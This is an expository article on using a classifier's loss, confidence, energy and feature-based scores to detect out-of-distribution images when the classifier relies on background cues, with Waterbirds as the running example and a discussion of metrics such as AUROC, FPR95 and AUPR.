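# Loss-based detection of unfamiliar inputs when a classifier relies on the background

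## Background cues and the kinds of unfamiliar input

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies pictures that do not resemble the classifier's training data, so that a person or a fallback procedure can handle them. Many detectors use a quantity that the classifier already provides, either its loss or its closely related confidence. The loss is the number that training makes small on familiar data, so a large loss suggests unfamiliar data.

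Suppose a classifier has two classes, waterbird and landbird, and its training photographs nearly always showed waterbirds on water. It has learned to treat water as evidence for "waterbird". The classifier then receives a photograph of a boat at sea. The boat belongs to neither class but is surrounded by water. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) use this case in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* to show how a network can output a known class with high confidence for an object from outside its training classes. A detector based on confidence would then accept the boat as an ordinary input.

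When a classifier relies on the background, whether its loss or confidence can reveal that an input comes from an unseen distribution depends on the kind of input, because the object and the background can each be familiar or unfamiliar independently. An unknown object in front of a familiar scene tends to get a low loss, but a known bird in front of the wrong scene can get a high loss even though the classifier has a correct class for it.

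### Classifiers, losses and detectors

A classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one real number for each class. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means more evidence for the class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit of class k. If the boat photograph yields a logit of 4 for waterbird and 0 for landbird (invented numbers), the softmax gives waterbird a probability of about 0.98 and landbird about 0.02. The probabilities always sum to 1 over the known classes, so "neither" gets no share.

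The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(true label). With the same two logits, a real waterbird would have a loss of about 0.02 and a real landbird a loss of about 4.02. Two equal logits give a loss of log 2, about 0.69, whichever label is right. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average loss over all training images, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). This average is the same whether a correct prediction is based on the bird or on the water behind it.

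The theory treats the training images and their labels as random draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution. Later images come from the test distribution, which in the textbook setting is the same one. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the training distribution and OOD if it comes from a different one. Strictly, these terms describe an image's source. A single picture may be possible under both distributions but much rarer under one.

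An anomaly detector computes a score for each input, higher when the input looks less like the training data, and flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold. Ming and colleagues use the opposite convention, with high scores for ID inputs, but the mechanism is the same. They describe the usual way to set the threshold, which is to let a high fraction of ID data, for example 95%, pass. This requires no OOD examples. It fixes the rate of false alarms on familiar data at about 5%, but does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs get through. The boat also has no true label among the two classes, so −log p(true label) is undefined for it, and a detector needs a score that can be computed without one.

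### What makes a cue spurious

A background cue is a property of the background that predicts the label in training but is not part of what the label means. It is one kind of spurious attribute. Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, look for spurious attributes by comparing a model's accuracy on images with and without a given attribute. A large gap suggests that the attribute is spurious but does not prove it. A model that misclassifies boats when there is no water behind them shows such a gap, and so does a model that misclassifies taxis that are not yellow. Yang and colleagues treat the water as spurious and the yellow as a healthy attribute on which the model relies too much, and they leave that judgement to a person who knows the domain. The statistics of the training set cannot distinguish the two cases, because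 both attributes are good predictors within that set.

Such cues are common in photographs that nobody arranged to contain them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects several examples from earlier work. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, most butterfly pictures also show flowers, and most pictures of the tench, a fish, show an angler holding it. Networks for diagnosing pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their chest X-rays.

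### The Waterbirds dataset

To study the problem in a controlled way, researchers need to set how often each object appears on each background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made this possible with Waterbirds, a dataset of composite pictures. The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 collection (CUB), which gives each bird's species and a pixel-level mask of its outline. Seabirds (albatross, gull, pelican, puffin and others) and waterfowl (mallard, grebe, merganser and others) are labelled waterbirds, and all other species are labelled landbirds. The researchers cut out each bird along its mask and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a collection of scenes. The water scenes come from the categories "ocean" and "natural lake", and the land scenes from "bamboo forest" and "broadleaf forest".

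In the training set they placed 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. That leaves four groups of very unequal size among 4,795 training images:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |

The four sizes appear in *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on the same dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues give the same numbers but swap both the bird types and the backgrounds, which would make waterbirds on water the largest group and landbirds on water the smallest. Sagawa and colleagues state that the smallest group, with 56 images, is waterbirds on land, so the table's order is correct. *Just Train Twice* (2021) calls the two large groups, where bird and background agree, the majority groups and the other two the minority groups, which are now the standard names.

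A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water labels 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, which is 95%. If its confidence matches the invented logits above, its average loss is about 0.22, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that always returns equal logits. A classifier can therefore achieve most of the possible reduction in training loss from the background alone.

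In the validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues instead divided each type of bird equally between land and water, mainly so that the rare groups would be large enough to measure. The background-only rule would get exactly half of such a test set right, and every image in the minority groups wrong. A real network falls somewhere between following this rule and recognising the birds themselves. The standard ERM network in their experiments, a ResNet-50 (a common convolutional architecture) pretrained on other images, classified all training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images it reached 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. The average is so high partly because Sagawa and colleagues weighted the groups by their share of the training set. The network had also learned something about the birds, since its worst-group accuracy was well above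 the zero that the background-only rule would get.

Studies of OOD detection usually rebuild the standard dataset. Ming and colleagues vary the share of each class's training images that show the class's usual background. They call this share the correlation strength r, use the same value for both classes, and train at r = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At r = 0.5 the background carries no information about the label, so this version serves as the control. Even their strongest setting is milder than the original's 0.95, which matters when comparing their figures with results on the standard set. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) uses a different split, in which 90% of the birds stand on their usual background in training and most stand on the other one at test time. That paper calls the background a "nuisance", a term used in one of the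 names below.

### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

Ming and colleagues model an image as x = τ(z_inv, z_e), where the function τ generates the pixels from two kinds of features. The invariant features z_inv are the cues essential to the label, such as a bird's colour or the shape of its beak. The environmental features z_e are all the cues that correlate with the label but are not essential to it, which here means the background. Each kind can be familiar or unfamiliar, so there are four combinations. The combination in which both are familiar includes two cases, because a known bird may appear on the background usual for its own class or on the one usual for the other class.

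| | Familiar background | Unfamiliar background |
|---|---|---|
| Known object | Ordinary input: a gull over the ocean (ID, majority group). Contradicting-background input: a gull in a bamboo forest (minority group) | New-background input: a gull on plain grey (covariate-shifted ID) |
| Unknown object | Shared-background input: a boat on the ocean (spurious OOD, shared-nuisance OOD) | Fully new input: a cat indoors (non-spurious or conventional OOD) |

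Every entry in the table except the ordinary input is a kind of unfamiliar input, but some are less unfamiliar than others. Nothing in the contradicting-background input is strictly new, because the standard training set already contains 56 gulls and other waterbirds in forests. The combination is just less frequent in training, where it makes up 5% of each class, than in the balanced test set, where it makes up 50%. It would be absent from training only at r = 1, a version that Kirichenko and colleagues also built. They also pasted the birds onto a uniform grey, which supplies the table's new-background example.

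Ming and colleagues call shared-background inputs "spurious OOD". Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call them "shared-nuisance OOD" and argue that they matter especially because anomalies and ordinary inputs tend to appear in the same settings in deployment. For example, a camera set up to photograph birds on a lake will capture boats on that lake far more often than cats in kitchens.

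The boat is only an illustration, and the usual test images don't contain one. Ming and colleagues took their spurious OOD images for Waterbirds from the land and water scenes of Places. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) states that these images show land or water alone and that the invariant part is empty. An image of an empty lake tests whether the background alone is enough to produce a confident prediction, but not what happens when a conspicuous foreign object competes with the background. Adding a boat might raise or lower the anomaly score. Some newer benchmarks are closer to the boat example. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds a set of real photographs of 24 kinds of animal on 8 kinds of background, with a test that leaves out two of the animal classes.

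For fully new inputs, Ming and colleagues use existing datasets unrelated to birds: SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, and the scene collections LSUN and iSUN.

The categories in the table are not sharply separated. "Water" in Waterbirds means oceans and natural lakes, so whether a concrete harbour counts as familiar is a matter of degree. Which row an input belongs in also depends on the task. If the classifier had to name the scene and ignore the bird, the boat at sea would be an ordinary picture of water.

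### Which kinds count as out-of-distribution

The term "out-of-distribution" literally covers any input from a distribution other than the training distribution, which includes all four kinds, but much of the detection literature reserves it for the unknown objects in the lower row. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates covariate shift, a change in what the images look like (such as a new style), from semantic shift, a change in the classes. It places semantic shift at the centre of most detection tasks because the model should make no prediction for an object outside its classes. A gull on grey has a correct label, which the classifier should give. Ming and colleagues make the same distinction and assign domain shift and covariate shift to the study of generalisation and robustness.

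Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that wanting an object classifier to become less certain when a known object appears in a novel context is in effect wanting a biased classifier, one whose recognition of the object depends on its surroundings. In their view, a shift in object identity should raise a flag, while the classifier should be robust to shifts in non-semantic factors such as the camera or the image compression. They add that the task determines which factors are semantic. For example, a bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should still recognise the bed.

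Some benchmarks ignore the distinction by treating one dataset as ID and every other dataset as OOD. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that this rewards a detector for telling the dogs of CIFAR, a set of small images, from the dogs of ImageNet. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that detectors rely so heavily on covariate shift that they easily mistake known objects under new conditions for OOD inputs. The paper calls such objects "covariate-shifted ID", the term used in the table. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023) proposes a definition based on the narrow view, in which an input is OOD when it lacks the information specific to any training class. Under this definition, an empty lake is OOD for a bird classifier, while a gull is ID on any background.

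The narrow usage is far from universal. The survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) includes covariate shift among the things to detect. It defines this shift as occurring when at least one covariate of an image, such as the imaging view or the acquisition protocol, differs from that of every training sample. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also treats both shifts as kinds of OOD, and argues that detectors should tell them apart because the right response may be to clean up the image, discard it or retrain the model. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes semantic and covariate shift as two orthogonal axes, the idea behind the rows and columns above. Even the meaning of "semantic shift" is unsettled. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic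 Difference Space*, blame its vagueness for benchmarks that are either trivial or practically impossible.

Someone who asks whether a high loss reveals "unseen distributions" may well mean all four kinds, and the narrow definition covers only half of that question. The choice of definition also affects what counts as a mistake. If a detector flags a gull in a bamboo forest, Ahmed and Courville would call it a false alarm. But an engineer who wants to hear about every image the classifier is likely to get wrong would want that flag, at least while the classifier still relies on the background.

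## How a loss becomes an anomaly score

Computing the cross-entropy requires the true label, which a new photograph doesn't have. One option is to use the loss only where labels exist: on the training set, on a labelled validation set, or on past inputs that somebody has since labelled. A high loss on these inputs can be informative, and on a training image it often indicates a member of a minority group. But this doesn't help with a new photograph of a boat at sea, which needs a decision on arrival. The other option is to use the classifier's top class in place of the missing label, so that a loss can be computed for every input.

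### Predicted-label loss and confidence

Write ŷ for the class to which the classifier gives the highest probability. The predicted-label loss is then

−log p(ŷ) = −log max_k p(k)

and max_k p(k) is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the commonest measure of a classifier's confidence. The logarithm preserves order and the minus sign reverses it, so the input with the highest predicted-label loss is always the one with the lowest MSP, and so on down the list. A threshold on one is also a threshold on the other: flagging every input with a loss above 0.105 is the same as flagging every input with an MSP below 0.9. "High loss" and "low confidence" therefore describe a single detector, provided that the loss uses the predicted label.

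Using the predicted label in place of the true label can hide misclassified inputs. The top class has at least the probability of the true class, so the predicted-label loss can never exceed the true-label loss, and it is lower whenever the classifier is wrong. Take a gull in a bamboo forest with logits of 0 for waterbird and 4 for landbird. Its true-label loss is 4.02, which would stand out, but its predicted-label loss is 0.02, the same as for a landbird with those logits. With K classes, the top class has a probability of at least 1/K, so the predicted-label loss is also limited to at most log K, or 0.69 for the two classes of Waterbirds, whereas the true-label loss has no upper limit.

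Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the MSP as a detection score. They computed the MSP of ordinary classifiers on test images and on images from other sources, then measured how well it separated the two sets. One of their measures was the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID input, so chance is 50%. A classifier for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, reached an AUROC of 95% against scene photographs from the SUN collection. A classifier for the handwritten digits of MNIST reached 85% against characters in printed typefaces.

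The same score separated correctly classified from misclassified test images, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10. This is useful if a person needs to review both unfamiliar and misclassified inputs. However, it also means that a low MSP alone does not distinguish an unknown object from a known one near the boundary between two classes.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against reading the MSP as the probability of being right. When they fed random Gaussian noise to the MNIST classifier, the mean MSP was 91%. The MSP still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most digits received values even closer to 1. Detection therefore depends mainly on how an input's MSP compares with those of familiar inputs, rather than on its absolute value.

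### Energy and the maximum logit

Inserting the softmax formula into the predicted-label loss gives

−log p(ŷ) = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_max

where z_max is the largest logit. If every logit rises by 3, both terms rise by 3 and the loss stays the same. It depends on how far the top logit lies above the others, and the overall level of the logits drops out.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this level. They use only the first term, with its sign reversed, and call it the energy:

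E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

A still simpler score is the largest logit, again negated so that higher means more anomalous. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) reports that this maximum-logit detector outperformed earlier methods in all its large-scale tasks, which involve high-resolution images and hundreds of classes.

Two images with logits (5, 1) and (2, −2) show the difference:

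| Anomaly score | Formula | Logits (5, 1) | Logits (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative MSP | −max_k p(k) | −0.982 | −0.982 |
| Predicted-label loss | −log max_k p(k) | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Entropy | −Σ_k p(k) log p(k) | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Negative maximum logit | −max_k z_k | −5 | −2 |
| Energy | −log Σ_k exp(z_k) | −5.018 | −2.018 |

The images are equally familiar by the first three scores, but the second is more anomalous by energy and maximum logit. Energy and maximum logit differ by exactly the predicted-label loss, so they are never more than 0.69 apart with two classes.

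Entropy, the third row, is low when one class has most of the probability. With many classes, it can rank inputs differently from the MSP because it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. Waterbirds has only two classes, so all the remaining probability goes to the other class, and MSP, predicted-label loss and entropy rank inputs identically, by the gap between the two logits.

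Liu and colleagues argue that the level of the logits is informative because training lowers the energy of familiar data. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. The energy depends mostly on the largest logit and decreases as that logit rises, so on balance it falls. They use the same argument to explain why the MSP does worse. Its logarithm equals E(x) + z_max, and on familiar data the first term tends to be low and the second high, so part of the signal cancels.

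Cross-entropy training does not by itself guarantee that familiar images end up with lower energy, because adding a constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its loss. Experiments are needed to check whether familiar images do have lower energy.

In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, energy mostly did better than MSP. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a CIFAR-10 image an MSP of 1.0 and an SVHN house number an MSP of 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Over six OOD datasets, energy reduced the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. The average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on two of the six datasets, including SVHN. Energy therefore improved detection mostly at the 95% threshold and much less in the overall ranking.

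### Scores that use the gradient of a loss

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keep the MSP but change how they compute it. Their method, ODIN, first divides every logit by a temperature T:

S(x; T) = max_k exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

It then alters the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x − ε · sign(−∇_x log S(x; T))

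Here −log S is the predicted-label loss at temperature T, and its gradient gives the change in that loss for a small change in each pixel. Shifting each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the loss makes the classifier more confident in the class it had already predicted. The anomaly score is −S(x̃; T), where x̃ is the altered image. Detection improves if the shift raises confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and Liang and colleagues found that it can do so. With T = 1000 and ε = 0.0012, the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier against crops from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

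At such a high temperature, the ranking depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average of all the logits. With two classes, as in Waterbirds, the temperature does not change the ranking, because dividing every gap between the two logits by the same number preserves the order of the gaps. If ODIN outperforms the MSP on Waterbirds, the improvement must therefore come from the altered pixels.

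Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset. Someone who doesn't know which inputs to expect in deployment has no such images, although the paper reports that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant.

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, differentiate a loss with respect to the network's weights instead of the pixels. Their score, GradNorm, avoids picking a label at all. It averages the cross-entropies that the input would have under each of the K labels in turn, takes the gradient of this average for the weights of the last layer, and adds up the absolute values. At a temperature of 1 the result has a closed form:

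GradNorm(x) = (1/K) · Σ_i |h_i| · Σ_k |1 − K p(k)|

where h is the feature vector, the list of numbers that enters the last layer. The first sum is large when the features are strongly active, and the second is large when the probabilities are far from uniform. Both tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so the anomaly score is −GradNorm(x).

Huang and colleagues also tried the gradient of the predicted-label loss. Familiar inputs have smaller gradients under this loss, because training has already minimised the cross-entropy on similar data. But the values for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap heavily, and on scenes from SUN the FPR95 was 48.35 percentage points higher than with GradNorm. For the predicted-label loss, the sum of absolute gradients equals 2(1 − MSP) · Σ_i |h_i|. On familiar inputs the first factor tends to be smaller, which lowers the score, and the second tends to be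 larger, which raises it. These opposing effects may explain the overlap.

For a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average FPR95 across four OOD datasets was 76.96% for MSP, 72.99% for ODIN, 71.03% for energy and 54.70% for GradNorm. These results are much worse than those on CIFAR-10, and even GradNorm accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images.

### Scores from the internal representation

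Zhang and Ranganath divide detectors into output-based ones, which are functions of the logits, and feature-based ones, which need the network's internal representation. MSP, energy, maximum logit and ODIN are output-based. GradNorm combines the two types, since its formula contains both the features and the probabilities.

The most widely used feature-based score is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied to this problem. They compute the mean feature vector μ_k of each class over the training images, and one covariance matrix C for the spread around these means. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the closest mean:

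min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. Lee and colleagues prefer this distance to the softmax because an input can be far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. If an input's features lay well beyond the cluster of waterbirds, on the side away from the landbirds, the MSP would be close to 1, but the distance to the nearest mean would be large.

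For a CIFAR-10 classifier at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, they report that the MSP rejected 32.47% of the house numbers in SVHN and the Mahalanobis distance rejected 54.51%. The distance's share rose to 96.42% when they altered the pixels much as ODIN does and combined the distances from all layers, using layer weights fitted on validation samples. The advantage did not carry over to ImageNet, where Huang and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance had the worst FPR95 of the five methods they compared, 81.69%. They suspect that a Gaussian distribution is a less realistic description of each class when there are so many classes.

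Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, use the activity in every layer. A layer consists of channels, each of which responds to some pattern at every position in the image. If the matrix F has one row per channel and one column per position, the Gram matrix F Fᵀ has a large entry wherever two channels are strongly active at the same positions. Sastry and Oore add versions that raise the activations to a power of up to 10 before multiplying, then take the corresponding root, which emphasises the strongest responses. Scoring then takes three steps:

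1. For each class, record the smallest and largest value of every matrix entry over the training images that the network assigns to that class.
2. For a new image, measure how far each entry falls outside the range of its predicted class, relative to the nearer limit.
3. Add up these deviations within each layer, divide by the layer's average deviation on held-out images, and sum over the layers.

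An image can thus have an MSP of 1 for "waterbird" and still get a high anomaly score if the classifier's internal activity on it is unlike its activity on the training images it predicted as waterbirds.

Nearest-neighbour scores don't require class means or ranges. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a version that rescales every feature vector to length 1 and uses the distance from the new vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors as the score. This method makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution.

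### Setting the threshold

Any of these scores becomes a detector once it has a threshold. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an explicit rule from conformal prediction, a statistical framework for guarantees of this kind. Applied to an image classifier, it works as follows:

1. Train the classifier and freeze it.
2. Compute the anomaly scores of N ID images that played no part in the training.
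3. Choose the tolerated rate of false alarms α, sort the N scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Flag every new input whose score is above it.

With 1,000 images and α = 5%, the threshold is the 951st score. A 5% rate requires at least 19 images, because with fewer the rule gives a position beyond the end of the list.

The rule guarantees that a new ID input stays at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. This requires the new input and the held-out images to be exchangeable, which they are if all are drawn independently from the same distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the same kind of guarantee for outlier detection and stresses that the choice of score still determines how many outliers the detector catches. Even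 random scores would meet the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over many possible held-out sets, while in practice there is only one. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) addresses this limitation by using a somewhat stricter criterion for flagging an input, so that the false-alarm rate stays below α with a chosen high probability.

Training images are unsuitable for step 2 because the network has been fitted to them. A network that has nearly memorised its training set has training losses close to zero. If 95% of them are below 0.001, a threshold at that value accepts only inputs with an MSP above 0.999. A new image of a gull over the ocean with an MSP of 0.98 has a loss of 0.02, twenty times the threshold, so the detector rejects it although nothing about it is unusual. The problem is worse with the nearest-neighbour score. Each training image is its own nearest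 neighbour at distance zero, so for k = 1 the threshold would be zero and the detector would reject almost every new image.

Images held out of training must also be independent of any data used to design the score, according to *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*. The same images therefore cannot be used to choose between, say, energy and Mahalanobis distance. The method in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) calibrates scores both during and after training, but only the calibration after training, when the model no longer changes, has a formal guarantee.

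The guarantee also allows all the false alarms to fall on one group. Birds on a contradicting background make up 5% of the Waterbirds training set. A detector could flag every such bird and no other, and its false-alarm rate on held-out data with the same proportions would still be 5%. A threshold from the balanced validation set holds the rate to 5% for an evenly mixed population, rather than for one with the training set's proportions.

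### Changing the training loss

The scores above are usually computed on a classifier trained with cross-entropy. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, tested whether another training loss would serve detection better. They trained the same architecture, a ResNet-18, with four losses:

- Cross-entropy, as before.
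- Prototype loss, a cross-entropy whose logits are negative squared distances to one learned point per class, plus a term that pulls each image's features towards the point of its class.
- Triplet loss, which compares an image with one of its own class and one of another class, and is zero once the second distance exceeds the first by a fixed margin.
- Average-precision loss, which rewards the network for ranking the images of a class above all others in that class's score.

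For cross-entropy and prototype loss they used MSP or entropy as the anomaly score, whichever did better on separate validation data, and for cross-entropy this was entropy every time. They used entropy for average-precision loss as well, and the distance to the nearest training image for triplet loss. The OOD sets came from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that separates "near" sets, which resemble the training classes, from "far" ones. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

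| Training loss | CIFAR-10 near / far | CIFAR-100 near / far | ImageNet-200 near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.23 / 90.98 | 80.94 / 80.46 | 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Prototype | 87.87 / 91.28 | 79.95 / 79.85 | 80.78 / 89.73 |
| Triplet | 88.85 / 92.25 | 76.95 / 80.50 | 74.44 / 84.70 |
| Average precision | 88.80 / 92.34 | 79.32 / 77.68 | 82.47 / 90.54 |

Cross-entropy is the most consistent loss. With ten classes, triplet and average-precision loss beat it by less than 1.5 points. With 200 classes, cross-entropy is best on both kinds of OOD set, and triplet loss falls far behind. Triplet loss is also less accurate on the known classes, with 68.12% on ImageNet-200 compared with 86.66% for cross-entropy.

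Genç and colleagues point out that the anomaly score changes along with the training loss, so these differences can't be attributed to the loss alone. They tested only shifts in the classes and did not control how strongly each class correlates with its background, so the ranking could differ for a network that has learned to recognise a background such as water. They also don't report FPR95, which can differ widely between scores with similar AUROCs, as it did for energy and the MSP.

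## How the quality of detection is measured

AUROC and FPR95 can disagree because AUROC summarises every possible threshold, whereas FPR95 describes only one. Both compare the anomaly scores of an ID test set with those of an OOD test set, so a detector's AUROC and FPR95 depend on both test sets. If the classifier relies on the background, the choice of OOD images can change the result from good to worse than chance.

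### The ROC curve and AUROC

Suppose a detector gives five ID inputs the anomaly scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and five OOD inputs the scores 0.04, 0.08, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 (invented numbers). A threshold of 0.35 flags one of the ID inputs and two of the OOD inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of ID inputs flagged on the horizontal axis and the share of OOD inputs flagged on the vertical axis, for every threshold. The threshold of 0.35 gives the point (20%, 40%). As the threshold falls, the curve moves up at each OOD score and right at each ID score, until the detector flags everything. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up before it goes right, and random scores give roughly the diagonal.

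AUROC is the area under this curve. In the example, the curve moves right five times, by 0.2 each time, at heights of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.76. AUROC also equals the share of pairs of one OOD and one ID input in which the OOD input has the higher score, with ties counting as half a pair. In the example, the OOD input has the higher score in 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 = 19 of the 25 pairs, or 76%.

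The AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores. If the highest score were 0.61 instead of 0.90, the AUROC would still be 76%. The MSP and the predicted-label loss always have the same AUROC and FPR95 because they rank inputs from familiar to unfamiliar in the same order.

### FPR95 and the meaning of "positive"

In practice a detector uses a single threshold. To accept 80% of the ID inputs in the example, it has to accept every score up to 0.10. It then also accepts the OOD inputs with scores of 0.04 and 0.08, which are 2 of the 5 OOD inputs, or 40%. FPR95 is the percentage of OOD inputs accepted when the detector has to accept at least 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, this means accepting all of them, so the threshold rises to 0.40, a third OOD input is accepted, and FPR95 is 60%.

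One unusual ID input was enough to raise the FPR95 by 20 points. On Waterbirds, the ID images with the highest predicted-label losses may well be those in which the bird and the background favour different classes. A balanced ID test set contains ten times as many of these images as a set with the original training proportions. The same network could therefore have a higher FPR95 on the balanced set, even with identical OOD images.

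The term "false positive rate" can be confusing. In many OOD papers, a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector let through, rather than a false alarm as in a medical test. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) explicitly counts ID as positive and OOD as negative, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) defines FPR95 as the fraction of OOD images accepted as ID.

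AUROC is the same under both conventions, but FPR95 is not, so a reader has to know which convention a paper uses. Suppose the OOD score of 0.30 in the example were 0.09. A detector that accepts 80% of the ID inputs would then also accept 60% of the OOD inputs, while a detector that flags 80% of the OOD inputs would wrongly flag 40% of the ID inputs.

Two OOD sets can be about equally hard by AUROC but differ widely by FPR95. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on a strong ImageNet classifier, EVA02-L. The best AUROC was 83.3% on one OOD set and 84.2% on another, but the best FPR95 was 48.2% on the first and 65.0% on the second.

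### Rare anomalies

AUROC and FPR95 are easy to compare between studies because they do not depend on how common OOD inputs are. An alarm is less useful when OOD inputs are rare, because a larger share of the flagged inputs are ID. For example, Ming and colleagues measured an FPR95 of about 74% for shared-background inputs on Waterbirds. With that FPR95 and a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, a detector given 10,000 inputs, 1% of them OOD, flags 26 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, is 26/521, or 5%.

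| OOD share of 10,000 inputs | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,300 | 250 | 84% |
| 10% | 260 | 450 | 37% |
| 1% | 26 | 495 | 5% |

A person checking the alarms in the last row looks at 19 ordinary images for every anomaly. Passing the detector also gives little reassurance, since 74 of the 9,479 accepted inputs (0.8%) are OOD, compared with 1% before detection.

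Even with an FPR95 of zero, the detector would flag 495 ordinary inputs along with 100 anomalies, a precision of 17%. Raising the precision would require a much stricter threshold, such as one that flags only 0.1% of ID inputs and so raises about 10 false alarms. That threshold lies at the extreme left edge of the ROC curve, which contributes almost nothing to the curve's area.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Recall is the share of OOD inputs flagged, and the curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. A common way to compute the area is to go down the list from the highest score and average the precision at each OOD input. In the five-and-five example, these precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4, 4/6 and 5/8, so the AUPR is 81%. If the test set contained ten copies of each ID input, the AUPR would fall to 51%, while the AUROC would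 remain 76%.

A detector that assigns random scores has an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) about equal to the share of positives in the test set. If 1% of the inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), this baseline is about 1% when OOD is the positive class and about 99% when in-distribution (ID) is. An AUPR therefore cannot be interpreted unless the paper states the proportions and which class it treats as positive.

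### What an average hides

Papers often average a metric over several OOD sets. For a network trained on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, Ming and colleagues report an FPR95 for energy of 74% on shared-background inputs and an average of 37% over three fully new sets. The average over all four sets would be 47%, which is not representative of either kind of input. It would be far too low for a lake camera whose unfamiliar inputs are mostly boats, and adding more sets like house numbers would lower it further without any change to the detector.

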